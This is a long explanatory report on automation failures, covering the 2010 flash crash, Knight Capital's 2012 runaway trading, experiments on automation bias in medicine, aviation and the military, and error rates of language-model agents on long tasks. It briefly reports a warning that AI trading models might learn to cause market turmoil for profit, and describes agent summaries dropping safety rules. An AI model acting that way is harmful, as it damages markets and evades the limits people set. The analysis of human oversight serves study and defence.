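CME Group (2010) objected to the regulators' focus on the fund company's order. It said that its markets and safeguards had worked properly and that the order was a genuine hedge. The 75,000 contracts made up only 1.3% of the 5.7 million E-minis traded that day, and less than 9% of the volume while the program was running. The exchange also argued that market sentiment was clear well before the order arrived.

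The order was probably legitimate, but a legitimate order can still set off a crash. Share of volume is also a poor measure of its effect, because the fast firms inflated volume by passing the same contracts around. A more useful comparison is with what longer-term investors bought and sold. From 2:32 to 2:45, the sellers among them sold more than 80,000 contracts net, while the buyers bought only about 50,000, leaving a gap of about 30,000. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by then, so without it there would have been slightly more buying than selling. This calculation is rough, since some investors may have bought only because the price had dropped, but it suggests that the order mattered far more than its 1.3% share of volume implies.

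High-frequency traders and market makers could not have absorbed the excess selling for long. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the two groups' combined net holdings did not exceed 6,000 contracts on any of the four days studied. The fund company's order was more than 12 times as large.

Other evidence partly supports the exchange. Kirilenko and colleagues cite an analysis by Menkveld and Yueshen, who found that half of the program's sell orders were limit orders, which set a minimum price. The data company Nanex went further and argued that the program never placed an order designed to trade immediately. Although they disagree, both suggest that the program was less crude than "regardless of price" implies, because at least half of its individual orders set a minimum price even though its overall rate of selling did not depend on price.

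Chilton thought the report had found "no one culprit". That seems right about the causes, but some were easier to remove than others. Nobody could have calmed the worries about Greek debt that afternoon, but the fund company could have chosen a different setting for its program.

### The role of the fast traders

Kirilenko and colleagues had a record of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, showing which accounts bought and sold. From more than 15,000 accounts, they picked those that bought and sold throughout the day while holding only small positions, and classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders. These 16 accounted for about 34% of volume over the three days before the crash and 29% on the day itself.

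Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues concluded in a 2011 draft of *The Flash Crash* that high-frequency traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse. Their conclusions were more guarded in the final version. They reported that the relation between price changes and high-frequency traders' holdings did not change significantly while the price was falling, although it did change for the slower market makers.

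The two conclusions are compatible, because normal behaviour can do more damage in abnormal conditions. Even on quiet days, the fast traders tended to sell just before the price dropped. They made about 34% of all sales that traded immediately against the best waiting buy orders, but about 55% of the last 100 such sales before the best buying price fell. When there are plenty of buyers, this selling makes a small price change happen a moment sooner, but when there are very few, it uses up the orders that are holding the price up.

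The study can't show how far the price would have fallen without the fast traders, and its statistical comparison doesn't establish cause. These traders were also early buyers of the program's contracts, so the fall might have started sooner without them. The study found that their trading pattern stayed the same, which makes safeguards harder to design, because a monitor looking for unusual behaviour by these firms might have detected none while the market fell 5%.

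### The case against Navinder Sarao

The trading records had another gap, because they included completed trades but not cancelled orders. This became important in April 2015, when a British futures trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, was under arrest and the CFTC alleged that he had contributed to the crash, as reported in Fox Business' *CME Group Says It May Review Flash Crash Stance After Sarao Arrest*. The case was about *spoofing*, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them before anyone can trade against them. A large false sell order makes other people think many contracts are for sale, so they may sell or hold back from buying.

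CME Group (2015) responded that it and the regulators had already concluded that the futures market did not cause the crash, but that it would look at any new information. This is a generous reading of the regulators' findings, because their account of the crash begins with a collapse of liquidity in that market.

Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, but his plea did not establish how much his orders moved the price on 6 May. False orders could have discouraged buyers and left the market thinner when the fund company started selling, so the two explanations could both be true. In that case the chain would also have contained false data, like the false missile track in Iraq, but put there deliberately. Spoofing in the futures market would not by itself explain why shares traded at one cent, which required the firms' withdrawal and the stub quotes.

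### AI trading systems that react alike

The selling program of 2010 followed a fixed rule that its user had chosen. Many trading systems now learn their rules from data, and different firms may use similar models. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that AI could lead firms to take increasingly correlated positions and act alike under stress, which would amplify a shock. It also said that a trading model might learn that turmoil is profitable and act to cause it.

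*AI and the stock market* (Goehmann, 2025) also attributes the 2010 crash to many algorithms with similar settings that triggered one another. Goehmann, a doctoral researcher at the London School of Economics, cites estimates that programs carry out 60 to 70% of trades. Goehmann also blames small data errors for the crash, but regulators found that data problems were secondary. Whichever is right, one of Goehmann's proposals to a UK parliamentary inquiry would be useful. Independent testers would feed trading systems duplicated quotes, missing values and inconsistent timestamps to see how they respond. In January 2026 the committee running that inquiry called for stress tests for AI-driven market shocks.

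Similarity between firms' systems explains only part of what happened in 2010. In the share market, many firms had trading pauses that were triggered by the same falling prices. The fall in futures depended more on differences between trading rules. The selling program followed volume, the fast traders limited their holdings, and the arbitrageurs followed price gaps, so trading under each rule produced changes that another rule reacted to. Making firms use more varied models would reduce the danger of them all leaving the market at once, but it would not necessarily prevent this kind of loop.

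Sudden swings in automated markets continued after 2010. Kirilenko and colleagues point to a sharp move in US government bonds on 15 October 2014 and suggest that such events may be part of a "new normal". These observed events show that a large, busy market can lose its liquidity within minutes, but they do not show that systems which learn are more dangerous than those with fixed rules.

In 2025 Federal Reserve economists Anne Hansen and Seung Jung Lee tested language models in a laboratory trading game previously used to study herding among people. The models relied more on their own information than the human players had and followed the crowd less. They could be made to herd when they were instructed to maximise profit and following others was profitable. This is mildly reassuring about bubbles, in which people buy because others are buying, but it is weaker evidence about crashes like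 that of 2010, where speed and vanishing buy orders mattered more than imitation. Copies of one model that receive the same news can also sell at the same moment without watching each other.

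## Knight Capital's 45 minutes of unintended trading, 2012

On the morning of 1 August 2012, two years after the flash crash, a program at Knight Capital bought and sold billions of dollars' worth of shares by mistake. Knight, a New Jersey broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million and was nearly ruined. The main source is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the regulator's case. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

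### A flag with two meanings

The fault was in Knight's order router, SMARS. The router received customers' orders, which Knight called parent orders, and sent smaller "child" orders to the exchanges to fill them. An old feature of the router, Power Peg, used a counter to track the shares traded and stopped sending child orders once the total matched the parent order.

Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code, so Power Peg would no longer stop when an order was complete. Knight did not retest Power Peg after the move.

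In July 2012 Knight was preparing to join a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders. It wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused an old flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order that had once switched Power Peg on. A "yes" sent the order to the new code on servers that had it, but still started Power Peg on servers that didn't.

Staff installed the new code in stages from 27 July, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight didn't require a second person to check the installation. Even a technician who updates each server correctly 99% of the time has about an 8% chance of missing at least one of eight.

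When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders after the customers' orders were complete. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the orders were complete but did not pass this information to the router.

Knight had received 212 customer orders through that server. In about 45 minutes, the router turned them into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares. That averages nearly 19,000 trades per customer order, and about 1,500 trades a second overall. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In another 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own and would have to buy back.

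Missing the eighth server set off the runaway trading, but it would have done little harm without the earlier mistakes. If the counter had still worked, the server would have filled the 212 orders by an outdated method and stopped. If Knight had chosen a new flag, Power Peg would probably never have started. The most serious error was therefore the untested change of 2005, which went unnoticed for years, like the outdated record of the school in Minab.

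### The cost of each minute

Knight Capital first estimated its loss at $440 million, a figure that Popper (2012) reported in *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* and that Srivastava and Sah also use. The firm later put its trading losses at $457.6 million, or $461.1 million with related costs.

Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes, an average of about $10.2 million a minute, but the rate probably wasn't constant. *Trading Program Ran Amok, With No ‘Off’ Switch* (Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced, 2012) compared trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange that morning with the average for the previous seven days. Volume was 12% above average in the first minute and 116% above it by the third. It peaked at 9:58, 28 minutes after the opening, and was close to normal again at 10:15.

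The table compares the constant rate with a rough alternative in which the loss per minute climbs steadily from zero to a peak at 9:58, then falls steadily to zero at 10:15. The total loss is $460 million in both cases.

| Router stopped after | Loss at a constant rate | Saving | Loss if the rate peaks at 9:58 | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $10 million | $450 million | $0.4 million | $460 million |
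| 5 minutes | $51 million | $409 million | $9 million | $451 million |
| 10 minutes | $102 million | $358 million | $37 million | $423 million |
| 20 minutes | $204 million | $256 million | $146 million | $314 million |

Knight's effect on prices is another reason to think that it lost less in the early minutes than in the later ones. When it bought a stock heavily, it pushed up the price of its next purchase. *Slow-Moving Capital and Execution Costs* (Bogousslavsky, Collin-Dufresne and Saglam, 2015) found that stocks rose by about 4% where Knight built up large holdings and fell by about 4% where it sold heavily. Prices took a day to return to normal. Knight had therefore bought at inflated prices and had to sell for less. If a firm trades at a steady pace and moves the price in proportion to the shares it has accumulated, trading for twice as long makes the loss four times as large.

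### Warnings that nobody used

Knight had a warning before the market opened. At about 8:01 the router began processing a separate group of orders for early trading, and an internal system started emailing a group of employees about a router error described as "Power Peg disabled". By 9:30 it had sent 97 of these emails. Knight had not designed them as alarms, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

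The SEC calls the emails a "potential opportunity" to fix the fault, and the cautious wording seems right. A reader would have needed to know what Power Peg was, nine years after Knight had stopped using it, and might have found the word "disabled" reassuring. The emails named the cause, so they should have been more useful after the opening, when staff were looking for it, but nobody used them then either.

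As soon as the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in PMON, the firm's main risk-monitoring tool. But PMON did not sound alarms or show each account's limit, and its figures became inaccurate when trading was heavy. The unwanted shares were also in an account that held trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where they came from.

Outsiders noticed quickly too. Martens (2012) quotes Eric Hunsader of the data company Nanex, whose monitoring software raised alarms on hundreds of stocks at the opening. Exchange officials called Knight at about 9:35, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012). If Knight had disconnected the router during that call, it would have lost between $9 million and $51 million under the table's assumptions.

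### The repair that made it worse

Knight left the router connected to the market while its technology team looked for the fault. In one attempted fix, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This was reasonable to try, since the trouble had begun on the new software's first day and restoring the previous version is a common remedy for a bad update.

But the previous version of the code contained Power Peg, and orders with the reused flag were still arriving, so the seven servers that had been working correctly began to make the same error as the eighth. If the router spread orders evenly, new orders would have set off the fault eight times as often as before. The SEC's order does not give the time of this attempted repair. The peak in volume at 9:58 would fit a repair made shortly before it, but it could have other causes.

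A repair can go wrong like any other step in the chain. People often make repairs in a hurry, before they fully understand the fault, and if they change every server at once, they can't first see the effect on one. Removing the new code would have been safe if Knight had also stopped sending orders with the flag. Disconnecting the router first would have been safer still. Knight would have lost some business, but its staff could then have tested their theories without losing millions of dollars a minute.

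Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues report that for more than half an hour, nobody at the firm managed to stop the trading. David Lauer, a former trader at another high-speed firm, told them he would have been surprised if it had lasted even a minute or two. The Wall Street Journal's sources said the exchange called Knight several times before deciding to shut the firm off, so the exchange, rather than Knight, seems to have stopped the trading.

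### Limits the rules already required

The SEC had adopted its market access rule in November 2010, and brokers had to comply from 2011. The rule requires a broker to have controls that keep its orders within a preset capital limit and block orders that are clearly wrong in price or size or that look like duplicates. The broker must review these controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

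Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but nothing stopped the router when the account exceeded that limit. The router built up positions worth $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that pace, the account would have passed its limit in less than a second, and even at a hundredth of that pace, in less than a minute and a half. Enforcing a limit this low might have halted legitimate trading on other days, because the account also had ordinary uses. But at the average pace, an enforced limit of $100 million would also have stopped the router within a minute.

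A simpler control would have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. It would not have depended on Power Peg's broken counter, and the mismatch was enormous. Knight had a price control that kept each order within 9.5% of the best price on the market, but it did not apply to orders that arrived before the opening for the opening auction, and all 212 orders were of that kind.

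Elsewhere at Knight, one trading group had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits. The firm also had a smaller accident in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data to generate live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved but did not ask whether other systems could send bad orders. Similarly, in its compliance review, it listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

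According to the SEC (2013), this was its first enforcement action under the rule. Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, about as much as it had lost every 70 seconds, on average, during the accident. Its shares had fallen 32% that day and 63% the next, and it had survived only by raising $400 million from investors.

Safeguards introduced after the flash crash helped other investors. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, said that new halts on individual shares and clearer rules for cancelling trades had limited the damage, as CMS's *SEC* (2012) reports. But the exchange reviewed 148 stocks and cancelled trades in only six, according to The Trade, so Knight had to keep most of what it had bought.

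The unintended trading also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half the trading and the price moved by more than 10%. This gave some investors worse prices and others better ones. Bogousslavsky and colleagues found that large investors' trading costs stayed higher for more than a week. The consequences could have been worse if Knight had run out of money. Robert Gasser, who ran the brokerage ITG, warned in the U.S. Senate's *Computerized Trading Venues* (2013) that such a firm might leave others to cover its shortfall through the clearing house, which settles trades between firms.

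### A runaway without machine learning

Power Peg was a fixed set of instructions that could trade with the firm's money, and it had lost the only instruction that would have made it stop. Schapiro's *Introductory Remarks at SEC's Market Technology Roundtable* attributes the accident to "basic technology 101 issues". A system without intelligence can therefore run out of control if it has the authority to act and no working stop. A cap on positions would have worked whatever kind of program was sending the orders.

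The Knight case is relevant to language models that trade. The US broker Robinhood has a help page called "Trading with your agent", cited in *TradeGauntlet* (2026). *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) classes Knight as a robustness failure with no attacker, and reports that none of the academic schemes for such agents describes order limits or a kill switch outside the language model. That is a serious gap in the designs, though agents in use may still have these controls. In the US, the market access rule also covers customers who trade through a broker's connection, whether or not they use AI.

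The Knight case is a poor guide to how often AI systems make mistakes, or what kind they make. Power Peg would have failed the same way every time, so one test in 2005 could have exposed the fault. A language model may respond differently to the same input, so a single successful test is much weaker evidence that it works. Power Peg also sent so many orders that outsiders noticed within minutes. An agent that made plausible but bad trades at a normal pace could stay within every volume limit and lose money for much longer.

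The ordinary software around an AI system can also fail. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026) describes a group of trading agents whose trading engine, after a deliberate configuration change, could not automatically close positions when their losses or gains reached a set level. The outage lasted 13 days, during which other processes closed 30 positions. The market rose sharply in that period, and leaving out the affected trades turns one agent's overall gain into a loss. Knight's losses exposed its fault, but here the missing safeguard coincided with better results, so people watching only the profits had little reason to look for a problem.

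## Experiments on people who check automated advice

Human review failed in most of the cases described so far, but accidents are a poor guide to how often it works, because mistakes that reviewers stop seldom make the news. Experiments give a fairer measure. Researchers give people advice, some of it deliberately wrong, and count how often people accept the wrong advice.

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, distinguishes two kinds of error. In an *omission error*, a person misses a problem because the automated aid failed to flag it. In a *commission error*, a person follows a wrong instruction without checking it or despite contrary evidence. A Patriot crew that fires at a false missile track makes a commission error. Maven users who waited for a warning about stale records risked an omission error. Omission errors are harder to prevent because the reviewer has nothing on the screen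 to doubt.

### Physicians and language models

About two-thirds of American physicians use language models, according to *First, do NOHARM* (2025), so recent trials have concentrated on physicians. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Its 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

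The physicians given flawed advice scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given error-free advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the three altered cases, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. Using the advice was optional, but about 70% of participants in both groups used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

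The trial had no group without AI, so it shows how much worse physicians did with wrong advice than with right advice, but not whether they would have done better alone. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They had 46 physicians answer 16 dermatology questions each, then showed them a language model's answers with the sources it cited, and let them revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

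The physicians could partly tell good advice from bad. They switched to the model's answer 64% of the time when it was right and they were wrong, and kept their own answer 65% of the time when they were right and it was wrong. If they had always deferred to the model, these rates would have been 100% and 0%.

The second figure varied widely with how physicians judged the model's citations. When they thought none of the cited sources supported the model's wrong answer, they kept the right one in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one source supported it, they did so in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and cause and effect may partly run the other way, since physicians already convinced by the answer may have judged its sources more kindly.

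In other trials, physicians instead made too little use of good advice. In 2024 Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six cases. Those who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those with only conventional resources had 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the model alone scored 16 points higher than the conventional group.

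*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two later trials with better results. In a 2025 trial, physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer, and in a 2026 trial, AI advice improved diagnosis. Neither trial found that physicians with AI were reliably better than AI alone. This weakens the case for human review, because a reviewer who is less accurate than the model improves the result only by overruling it mainly when it is wrong.

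There is less evidence from working clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes from physicians who had a chatbot's help in their consultations with notes from physicians who did not, and found no detectable difference. This suggests that physicians were not copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale. But a comparison of overall patterns could easily miss a few wrong conclusions among many notes.

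### Radiologists and pathologists

Medical images allow a clearer test, because tissue samples or years of follow-up can show who was right. In the best-known experiment, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they thought came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

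| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made little difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, more experienced radiologists did much better, but even the most experienced group rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly. *Augmentation or erosion?* warns against applying these figures directly to practice, since the AI was simulated and was wrong in 30% of the later cases. The radiologists also never read the mammograms without advice, so the benefit of right suggestions may account for some of the difference in accuracy between right and wrong ones.

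In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the UK's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases unaided and then read them again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI missed. The median reader detected 71% of these alone but only 39% with the AI, a drop from about ten cancers to five or six. The readers made these omission errors even though they had found many of the same cancers unaided.

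The AI had also wrongly flagged 14 cases without cancer. Readers correctly cleared 39% of these with the AI, up from 21% without it, although they should have done worse if they were simply following it. The system gave each flagged area a suspicion score, and low scores may have reassured them. Or readers may have become less willing to call anyone back for more tests, which would explain both the missed cancers and the fewer false alarms. The readings with AI always came second, so the study can't separate the AI's effect from any other change over the six weeks.

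Results from smaller studies also conflict on how much experience protects people. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans, some with false alarms from an AI. Inexperienced readers rated the scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only seven with the false alarms. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings either way. In a study from Milan, radiologists of unspecified experience followed deliberately wrong advice in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*.

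AI can improve results overall even when some automation bias remains. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments on knee scans. AI raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%, which cut their errors by more than two-thirds. The researchers attributed almost half of the remaining errors to automation bias.

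*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports the most reassuring figures, from a randomised trial in which pathologists worked with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, or 2.3%. By the study's strictest definition, adopting a wrong AI answer harmed the pathologists' judgement in 12 observations, or one for every ten AI errors. This rate is far lower than in the experiments with planted errors. The AI's natural mistakes may have been easier to recognise than planted ones, or may have occurred in cases that the pathologists would also have got wrong alone.

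### The first experiments, in simulated cockpits

Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, and Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA, began studying automation bias in the 1990s because airlines were automating their cockpits. In one experiment, 80 students did a simplified flying task on a computer. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button when a gauge entered a red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do.

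The session contained 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The researchers had told the students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always right. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

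The students followed the aid even when it contradicted instruments they knew were accurate. Too much trust in the aid can't explain this, because they underestimated its reliability. They thought it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%.

The aid still raised their overall score from 83.7 correct responses to 88.7. The totals imply that people got about 11 more events right among the 88 on which the aid worked, and about six fewer among the 12 on which it failed. At those rates, an aid that failed on more than about a fifth of events would do more harm than good, assuming people didn't become more careful with a worse aid.

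Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss unannounced events and to follow wrong instructions. Professional pilots had similar difficulties. When Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots of highly automated aircraft, some later "remembered" seeing confirming signs that had not been there. Asking reviewers afterwards whether they checked is therefore unreliable.

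In a 2010 review of this research, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained the bias through attention. When several tasks compete for people's limited attention, they shift it away from whatever the automation seems to be handling. This is sensible when the aid is reliable, but it makes them less likely to notice when it fails. Heavy workload makes the problem worse. Sometimes people look at information that contradicts the advice without taking it in. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that the bias affects experts as well as novices and that training or instructions can't prevent it.

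The UK mammography study gives this account some support. Eye-tracking showed that readers' gaze settled less often when they looked at cancers the AI had missed, at 0.44 fixations a second compared with 0.47, but this difference seems too small to explain the whole fall in detection. Skitka's results fit only in part. If the aid had freed the students' attention for the joystick task, they should have followed the target better, but they did not, and they found the work just as hard as the students without the aid.

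### Aircraft recognition and target selection

Most military evidence comes from simulated decisions. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) showed pictures of aircraft to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. They then received advice, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

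People's reliance on the AI varied with how much they knew about AI, which the researchers measured with a single score combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. The chance of switching an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the lowest score, 25% for those with a moderate score and 16% for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding.

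The study counted every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so it measured reliance more than error. Participants got an average of only 2.65 out of five practice pictures right, barely better than guessing, so it was reasonable for them to accept help.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. On the easier pictures, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Those percentages seem to include trials in which the advice was right. When the researchers looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for other differences, they found rates of about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public.

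Military education or greater skill at the task may explain the gap. The cadets got 77% of their practice pictures right, compared with 52% for the public, and statistically adjusting for five practice answers may not account for the whole difference in skill. Both groups reportedly rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, but this figure is doubtful. The number of trials roughly matches a count of every easier picture with AI advice, so many of these "rejections" may be cases in which the advice matched the answer the person had already given.

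*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes an experiment with serving personnel, conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from AI software, especially if many civilians might die. The study's abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, gives the sample as 2,015 Israeli military personnel, who used a replica of a real targeting system.

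This is good evidence against the assumption that soldiers approve whatever a computer recommends. But people can distrust a system in general and still fail to spot its mistakes, as Skitka's students did. Deciding on a few imagined strikes also differs from approving targets all day under pressure from commanders.

### Which remedies work

Having people decide before they see the advice should help, because they can then compare it with their own answer. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that both lay people and physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation first. But the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study all answered first and still abandoned about a third of their correct answers when the model was wrong. The 2026 trial in *AI Consilium* found that AI advice helped in either order, perhaps because deferring to a model does little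 harm when it is usually right. Deciding first also means doing the work twice, which uses up much of the time the automation was supposed to save.

More time seems to help only when people use it to check. The physicians in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes per case and still accepted planted errors. In 2021 Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs that made people wait for the advice, request it or answer first. These reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but participants liked them least. People also defer more as advice becomes harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. Quick access to a separate source may therefore help reviewers more than another ten minutes with the same screen.

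Explanations of automated advice have had mixed results. In a trial by Jabbour and colleagues, biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and pictures explaining the AI's reasoning did not correct this. The citations in the dermatology study probably helped physicians accept good advice, but they may also have made bad advice more convincing. In the Israeli experiment, more detailed information removed the preference for human officers, which corrected unjustified distrust but does not show that people caught more errors. An explanation is most useful when it contains facts that the reviewer can check elsewhere. In a hiring experiment that BrainFacts describes, ratings on several factors worked better than one overall score.

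Telling people how confident to be in a system works only if the information is accurate. West Point cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, while a matched group of civilians hardly reacted. The cadets' response was sensible, but it could not improve their answers because the researchers had made the advice right or wrong at random, regardless of the label. A better design would display the system's confidence in each recommendation and compare it with how often the system was right.

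Skitka and colleagues found that teaching people about automation bias reduced commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice, but not omission errors, in which they miss a problem the system didn't flag. This finding qualifies Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion, although the trial in Pakistan shows that people can still make commission errors after 20 hours of general instruction. Practice on real failures might work better, because people would learn which mistakes a system tends to make.

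Reminding people of their responsibility did not help in the hiring experiment either, and Mosier and colleagues found that making pilots accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but this may reflect the kind of people they were more than anything an employer can instil.

Developers can also change the system instead of the reviewer. After the knee study, the researchers adjusted their model to give it fewer opportunities to mislead clinicians. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the UK team wants manufacturers to prioritise reducing missed cancers, because readers may dismiss false alarms. The team says manufacturers should do this without adding prompts, since readers spent 34 seconds on cases with four or more prompts and 25 seconds on cases with none.

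### Twenty mistakes in a thousand recommendations

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations a day and 2% of them, or 20, are wrong. A reviewer who checks them against an independent source and catches 80% of the errors will miss four. Another reviewer checks them against the same faulty record the system used. Because nearly everything seems consistent, that reviewer catches only 10% of the errors and misses 18.

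| Review | Mistakes let through each day |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| One reviewer with an independent source | 4 |
| One reviewer with the same faulty record | 18 |
| Two reviewers with separate independent sources | About 1 |
| Two reviewers with the same faulty record | 16 to 18 |

The figure for two reviewers holds only if their errors are independent, and two people who read the same faulty record may catch no more mistakes than one person would. Hiring a second reviewer without adding a new source of information could therefore double the cost for almost no benefit. A reviewer who resisted wrong instructions as rarely as Skitka's students did, about a third of the time, would let 13 mistakes through.

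Reviewers also reject some correct recommendations. If the reviewer with an independent source wrongly rejects 5% of the 980 correct ones, they will make 49 mistaken objections a day and 16 valid ones, so about three out of four objections will be mistaken. Colleagues may start to treat the reviewer as an obstacle, and the reviewer may start to object less often. The same can happen to a person who approves an agent's requests one at a time.

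Making the system more accurate doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Lyell and Coiera's 2016 review, which Kahn and colleagues cite in the West Point study, found that people made more automation bias errors with an aid that was consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. If the system in this example improved until only 1% of its recommendations were wrong, it would make ten mistakes a day. But if reviewers came to trust it more and caught only half of them, five would get through, one more than before. An organisation can check for this the way the experimenters did, by planting some wrong recommendations among the real ones, counting how many its reviewers stop, and removing the rest before anyone acts on them.

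## Language-model agents on long tasks

An agent that repairs a program or books a trip may take hundreds of actions, most of which depend on earlier ones. Reviewing every action would take up most of the time the agent was supposed to save. The length of the tasks an agent can finish alone therefore depends on how often it makes mistakes and whether anything corrects them.

### How an agent works

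An agent is a language model inside a *harness*, the ordinary software that connects it to its tools. The harness sends the model the *context*, a text containing the task, a list of tools and a record of previous steps. The model returns some reasoning and an action, such as opening a file or running a search. The harness carries out the action, adds the model's output and the result to the context, and sends it back. This loop continues until the model marks the task as finished or the harness stops it.

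The model keeps no memory between rounds, so its earlier output becomes its later input. If it wrote in round 5 that a test had passed, it will read that sentence in round 50 alongside results that the tools actually produced. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that builds a database table early on and forgets to exclude deleted records. The agent uses the table in every later analysis, so all the results are too high even if each later query is correct.

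A context also has a maximum length, so harnesses often replace its older parts with a summary. This can remove things the agent still needs. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, describes research in which summaries dropped the safety rules an agent had received at the start. The rules had not come up since, so they did not seem relevant to the task.

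### Step accuracy and task length

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the product rule around to find how long a task an agent can finish at a chosen success rate s. With step accuracy p, independent errors and no corrections, the chance of completing H steps is pᴴ. Setting this equal to s and taking logarithms gives H × ln(p) = ln(s), so

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

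The table shows how many whole steps an agent can complete at three success rates.

| Step accuracy (p) | 50% success | 90% success | 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 99% | 68 | 10 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 692 | 105 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,053 | 100 |

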